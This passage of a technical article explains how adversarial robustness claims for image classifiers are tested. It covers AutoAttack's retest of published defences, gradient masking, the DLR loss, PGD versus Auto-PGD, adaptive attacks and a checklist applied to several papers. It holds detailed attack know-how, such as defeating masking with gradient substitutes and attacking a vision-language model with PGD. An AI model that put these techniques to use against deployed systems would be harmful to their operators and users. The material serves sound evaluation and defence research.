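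Awad and colleagues also compare the two figures in the top row and conclude that adversarially trained networks share a weakness. This comparison is less reliable because adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on unaltered images, which may partly explain the lower figure. Comparing surrogates on the same targets avoids this problem. The experiment doesn't include NI-FGSM, and its transfer table covers only MIG, so it can't show whether the look-ahead helps more with one kind of surrogate than the other.

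An attacker can also adapt the surrogate for transfer. DRA, another method in the 2026 benchmark, retrains the surrogate so that its gradients move an image away from images typical of its class. The benchmark uses MI-FGSM by default for methods that change only the surrogate. The average success rate on the 12 unseen targets was 85.8% with the retrained ResNet-50, compared with 33.1% for MI-FGSM on the ordinary one. On the adversarially trained target, retraining raised the success rate from 40.6% to 70.8%, while the look-ahead had added 0.2 points.

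## What these comparisons say about robustness claims

A robustness claim is usually based on one number, the accuracy that remains after an attack. Whoever proposes a defence normally chooses the attack too, and every failed search for an adversarial example counts in the defence's favour. If the attack is weak against the new defence, the reported accuracy is inflated, and the defence looks like an advance in a table beside older models that stronger attacks have already tested.

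### The 2020 retest

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that nobody would have to choose or tune an attack for each defence. In 2020 they ran it with the same settings on 49 deterministic models (the same image always gives the same output) from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight. The median reduction, calculated from their results, was 3.9 points.

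The table shows six of the CIFAR-10 models, all attacked with a budget of 8/255, in order of their published figures.

| Model or defence | Published robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% | −32.25 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.93% | −39.97 |
| Carmon2019 | 62.5% | 59.53% | −2.97 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | −23.96 |
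| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.04% | −3.00 |
| Pang and colleagues, no adversarial training | 31.4% | 0.00% | −31.40 |

The retest changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Sixteen of the CIFAR-10 models tested at this budget had higher published scores than the model from Mądry and colleagues, which had 47.04%. Under AutoAttack, seven of those 16 were less robust than that older model.

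A few of the comparisons are imperfect because some papers measured robust accuracy on only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain three of the networks from released code, including two of the 13 with the largest drops. Neither problem could plausibly explain drops of 30 points on models that the original researchers supplied. Eleven of the 13 came from papers accepted at leading conferences, so peer review had not caught the overestimates.

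A better optimiser alone would have corrected fewer than half of the published figures. When Croce and Hein looked at AutoAttack's four parts separately, Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss gave a figure lower than published for 21 of the 49 models. Auto-PGD on a different, targeted loss did so for 45, FAB for 39 and Square Attack for 17.

### Gradients that round to zero

Cross-entropy can mask a network's gradients when the network is very confident, because every term of the loss gradient is then close to zero. In exact arithmetic, a sign step would still work, since it moves a pixel equally far for small and large gradient entries. But in 32-bit arithmetic, a wrong class's probability rounds to zero once the true class's logit exceeds that class's logit by roughly 90 to 104, depending on how the hardware treats very small numbers. When this happens for every wrong class, the gradient is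 exactly zero, so the sign step doesn't change the pixels and the attack fails.

A network can have such large logits without being any more robust. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 changes no predictions, because the largest logit stays the largest. Every adversarial example therefore still works, but an attack on the cross-entropy loss may no longer find it.

Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model from a 2019 paper by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images, first on the original network and then on copies with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original network, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits doesn't change the predictions, but it made the same attack far more effective.

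More computation doesn't solve this problem. On the full test set, the model classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. In the comparison of optimisers on 43 models, Auto-PGD and all six versions of PGD left it with 78.94% robust accuracy on cross-entropy, even with five starts each. PGD with steps of $\epsilon/4$ on the CW loss reduced its robust accuracy to 40.28%. The original paper reported 43.17%, so the problem had little effect on its evaluation.

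### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

To make an attack independent of the size of the logits, Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_w - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here $w$ is the wrong class with the largest logit, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. The numerator is the CW loss. Multiplying all logits by a constant multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the ratio either, because the constant cancels. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the prediction is right and is positive when the prediction is wrong.

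The example from the opening section shows the difference. The first class is the true one.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | CW loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.41 | −1 | −0.50 |
| 2,000, 1,000, 0 | 0 after rounding | −1,000 | −0.50 |
| 1.4, 1.5, 0 | 0.86 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 1,400, 1,500, 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.07 |

The CW loss grows with the logits, but this rarely matters for a sign step, because multiplying the loss by a positive constant doesn't change the signs of its gradient. Only an extreme scale could cause problems. Across the 43 models, robust accuracy measured with the CW loss was up to 21 points higher than with DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

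The average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD on those 43 models was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the CW loss and 48.53% with DLR. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average by 5.47 points. Switching from PGD with momentum and steps of $\epsilon/4$ to Auto-PGD lowered it by only 0.84 points.

The larger of these averages, 5.47 points, comes almost entirely from eight of the 43 models, and one model accounts for more than a third of it. Cross-entropy was the stronger loss on at least 19 models, usually by less than two points. For example, Auto-PGD left the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues with 44.56% accuracy under cross-entropy and 46.03% under DLR. An evaluator should therefore add a second loss rather than replace the first.

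The network with the largest change came from the 2020 paper by Pang and colleagues, which proposes training with a different loss. The network, which had no adversarial training, classified 93.52% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. One run of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left 89.48% correctly classified, which looks almost perfectly robust, and five runs left 85.58%. Auto-PGD on the targeted version of DLR left 0.00%, as did FAB. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4%, so they had used a more effective attack than Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, but their figure was still far too high.

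The targeted loss tries to make one chosen wrong class $t$ overtake the true class:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)}$$

The new term $s_4$ is the fourth-largest logit. The denominator has to change because the original one is $s_1 - s_3$. An attack aimed at the third-ranked class would have a numerator of $s_3 - s_1$, so the loss would be stuck at −1 and give no gradient. AutoAttack's nine targets are the wrong classes with the largest logits on the unaltered image.

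Targeting also helps on models without obvious masking. Compared with ordinary DLR, it lowered the robust accuracy of Carmon2019 from 60.64% to 59.54% and that of the feature scattering model from 48.96% to 37.29%. The targeted attack used 900 iterations per image and the ordinary one used 500, so part of the gain could come from the extra iterations.

### Masking that a new loss does not remove

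Some defences make gradients unhelpful in ways that no choice of loss can fix. For example, k-winners-take-all, published by Xiao and colleagues in 2020, makes the network's output jump as the input changes, so a gradient measured on one side of a jump gives no information about the output on the other side.

The published robust accuracy was 52.4%. FAB, which relies on gradients, left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as without an attack. Auto-PGD reduced it to 39.99% with the cross-entropy loss and 32.34% with the targeted loss. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. Even that was too high, since robust accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0% when Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts.

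Randomised defences cause another problem, because the gradient can differ each time the attacker computes it. Croce and Hein handled this by averaging 20 gradients at each point before taking a step. They tested randomised defences in nine settings. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven. Cross-entropy loss worked best here. Maximising it keeps lowering the true class's probability after the label has changed, so the altered image is more likely to be misclassified again on the next random draw.

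### The dispute over PGD and Auto-PGD

Doldo and colleagues disagree with Croce and Hein about which optimiser is stronger. They report that PGD alone is often a stronger attack than Auto-PGD on seven CIFAR models from RobustBench. Their PGD ran for up to 500 iterations with steps of $\epsilon/4$. For Auto-PGD, they used AutoAttack's implementation with the cross-entropy loss, 500 iterations and five random restarts.

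| Model | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Auto-PGD | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving_edm, CIFAR-100 | 45.02% | 56.48% | +11.46 |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-100 | 38.93% | 38.46% | −0.47 |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 48.41% | +0.22 |
| Improving_trades, CIFAR-100 | 40.30% | 51.01% | +10.71 |
| Carmon2019, CIFAR-10 | 62.02% | 69.35% | +7.33 |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-10 | 59.05% | 70.09% | +11.04 |
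| R18_ddpm, CIFAR-10 | 59.61% | 58.38% | −1.23 |

Croce and Hein had tested one of these models, Carmon2019, with the same loss and the same $\epsilon$. The model still classified 61.74% of images correctly after one Auto-PGD run of 100 iterations, and 61.47% after five runs. Doldo and colleagues count 3,467,500 iterations on the 6,935 images that survived their attack, or 500 per image. That is as many as five runs of 100, yet their attack missed adversarial examples that Croce and Hein's attack had found for about 790 images.

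Under PGD, the same model kept 61.86% accuracy in Croce and Hein's test, which used steps of $\epsilon/4$ and five starts, and 62.02% in the test by Doldo and colleagues. These figures are so close that the two teams seem to have attacked the same network on the same images, and the conflict seems to come from the Auto-PGD run.

Doldo and colleagues attribute their result to testing newer architectures without tuning the attack. That can't explain the Carmon2019 result, because Croce and Hein attacked the same network in 2020 and also used the same Auto-PGD settings for every model. A mistake that affected all seven runs equally, such as too small a perturbation budget, is unlikely, because Auto-PGD gave results close to PGD's on three models. A setup difference that matters for only some models, such as the image scaling each model requires, would fit the pattern. But this is a guess, because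 the paper doesn't link to the code behind the comparison.

The 69.35% figure is a valid but loose upper bound on robust accuracy, and it is poor evidence that PGD beats Auto-PGD. The other three models support a more modest claim for PGD, which came within about 1.2 points of Auto-PGD and, with cycle detection, used less than a tenth as many iterations on surviving images.

Auto-PGD can also legitimately score worse than PGD when the loss is a poor proxy for the result that matters. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) attacked EMS-YOLO, a network that locates objects in pictures, by lowering its total confidence in its detections. Auto-PGD removed 89% of the detections, while ten-step PGD removed only 29%. Yet the network's accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.056 under Auto-PGD and 0.042 under PGD. This difference is smaller than the 0.03 variation between runs on unaltered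 images, so it doesn't establish that PGD was stronger.

Kang and Baek's results are better evidence for trying more steps. Their main finding is that the attacked detector keeps most of its detections, but nearly all of them are wrong. This pattern was very strong with ten steps, mostly gone with 100 and almost absent under Auto-PGD. They argue that the pattern is a property of the network, not a sign of uninformative gradients, but the ten-step result alone would mislead readers about the effect of a stronger attack.

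### RobustBench and the limits of AutoAttack

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) report in *NERO-Net* that RobustBench uses AutoAttack as a common test, which prevents each paper from choosing its own attack. They counted almost 100 entries for defences against maximum-norm attacks. The common test makes those entries comparable, but it can't suit every defence.

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), Yao, Bielik and colleagues built a program that designs an attack for each defence. The program, Adaptive AutoAttack, is unrelated to the Adaptive Auto Attack in the earlier cost comparison. It searches over combinations of attack algorithms, settings and loss functions. It also looks for changes that make the network easier to attack, then tests the resulting adversarial images on the original network.

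One such change is to remove a layer. Another is to keep an operation whose gradient is not useful when computing the output, but replace it with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. For example, a defence that rounds pixel values has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The attacker can leave the rounding in place and compute the gradient as if rounding had not changed the values.

Yao and colleagues tested 24 defences. On ten of them, their program produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, it found attacks of similar strength that typically ran twice as fast. The comparison was reasonably fair because they gave AutoAttack the same gradient substitutes, without which its gradient-based parts would have failed on some defences.

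An attack that defenders adapt to their own defence may still be too weak. Yao and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences by hand, using nine loss functions. Each defence had come with its own adaptive attack, but none of these attacks had been sufficient.

Croce and Hein had anticipated this criticism. They presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack. On that reading, the results of Yao and colleagues undermine papers that treat a good AutoAttack score as sufficient evidence of robustness, but not the use of AutoAttack as a common yardstick.

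Other critics object to the amount of computation AutoAttack requires. Doldo and colleagues found that plain PGD came within one point of RobustBench's figures on all but one of their ImageNet models, within three on CIFAR-10 and within seven on CIFAR-100. Valentim and colleagues report that FAB and Square Attack lowered the accuracy of their adversarially trained networks by less than 0.1 points, and suggest leaving them out. That would cut nearly 80% of AutoAttack's passes on an image that survives every attack. Leaving them out seems sensible for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but on k-winners-take-all it could have left the measured accuracy nearly 14 points above the 18.50% that all four attacks reached together.

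### Checks on a robustness claim

These results suggest six checks. A reader who can't run the model can at least see which of them a paper reports.

1. **More steps.** Accuracy should stop falling as the number of iterations grows. A flat curve shows that this particular search has finished, which may only mean that PGD is going in circles or that its gradients are zero.
2. **Several step sizes.** One defended CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests had 17.04% robust accuracy under PGD with steps of $\epsilon/10$ and 4.39% with steps of $2\epsilon$. On another, the longer step raised the figure from 1.89% to 9.67%.
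3. **Restarts.** These usually gain little. A large gain suggests that single runs often get stuck.
4. **Another loss.** An attack on cross-entropy alone can miss nearly everything, as on the models from Atzmon and Pang and their colleagues. The CW or DLR loss exposes this at little extra cost.
5. **A gradient-free attack.** If random changes beat a gradient attack, the gradient attack is failing. The cause need not be deliberate masking, since Square Attack matched or beat the other parts of AutoAttack on all nine MNIST models, including one with standard adversarial training.
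6. **An attack adapted to the defence.** This matters most when a defence adds something unusual, such as randomness, rounding or a detector for suspicious images.

A reader can also look for contradictions in the published numbers. True robust accuracy can't rise with the perturbation budget, because every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* reports that Llama 3.2 Vision answered 42.8% of questions about images correctly without an attack and 32.4% under PGD with a budget of 4/255, but 37.4% with a budget of 128/255.

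The last figure is at least five points too high, because an attacker with the larger budget could reuse the images from the smaller one. This assumes that both runs used the same 500 questions, as the identical starting accuracy suggests. The paper concludes that Llama is more robust than the other model, LLaVA, particularly at large budgets, but its own results show that the attack was underperforming at those budgets. All the attacks were PGD on a single loss, with 5 to 30 steps, so the study omits most of the six checks.

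### The checks applied to NERO-Net

Valentim and colleagues provide a fuller test case because they report several attacks of increasing strength. Their program, NERO-Net, evolves network designs to find one that resists attacks even without adversarial training. It randomly changes a design, trains the resulting networks on CIFAR-10 and keeps those that do well on both unaltered and attacked images.

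The search used FGSM to attack candidate networks. Valentim and colleagues acknowledge that FGSM can overstate robustness, but they expected a stronger attack to reduce every candidate's accuracy to nearly zero, leaving the search no basis for choosing between them. They then compared the best evolved network with NSGA-Net, the design from which the search had started. The attack figures are shares of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack. They are averaged over ten training runs, with an attack budget of 8/255.

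| Attack | Evolved, ordinary training | NSGA-Net, ordinary training | Evolved, adversarial training | NSGA-Net, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.47% | 95.55% | 84.08% | 84.89% |
| FGSM | 47.88% | 39.73% | 60.09% | 64.93% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.13% | 0.00% | 44.69% | 50.75% |
| AutoAttack | – | – | 40.40% | 47.13% |

With ordinary training, the first check is enough to rule out robustness, because an attack of twenty small steps reduces the accuracy of both networks to almost zero. Under FGSM, which takes one large step, the evolved network withstands the attack on 47% of its images, eight points more than the older design. The search seems to have found a network whose loss curves enough to make a single large step less effective, which is a much weaker property than robustness. Valentim and colleagues say it would be misleading to call this network robust, although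 their abstract cites the 47% figure as a sign of "inherent architectural robustness".

The figures for adversarial training are better supported. AutoAttack covers several of the checks at once because it varies the step size, uses two losses and includes a gradient-free attack. It gave the evolved network a figure only 4.29 points lower than 20-step PGD did. The evaluation doesn't include an adapted attack, but the networks are ordinary convolutional ones with no special defence to work around.

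The paper also reports that the evolved network resists attacks with a Euclidean limit better than NSGA-Net does, scoring 70.98% against 60.79% after adversarial training. That comparison used only the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack. Valentim and colleagues dropped the others after initial tests suggested that they added little, so the final figures include no gradient-free attack.

Robust accuracy also depends on which images are counted. The abstract reports an "overall accuracy" of 40% against AutoAttack for the evolved network, but that figure (40.40%) covers only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Over all test images, its robust accuracy was 33.96%, while NSGA-Net's was about 40%.
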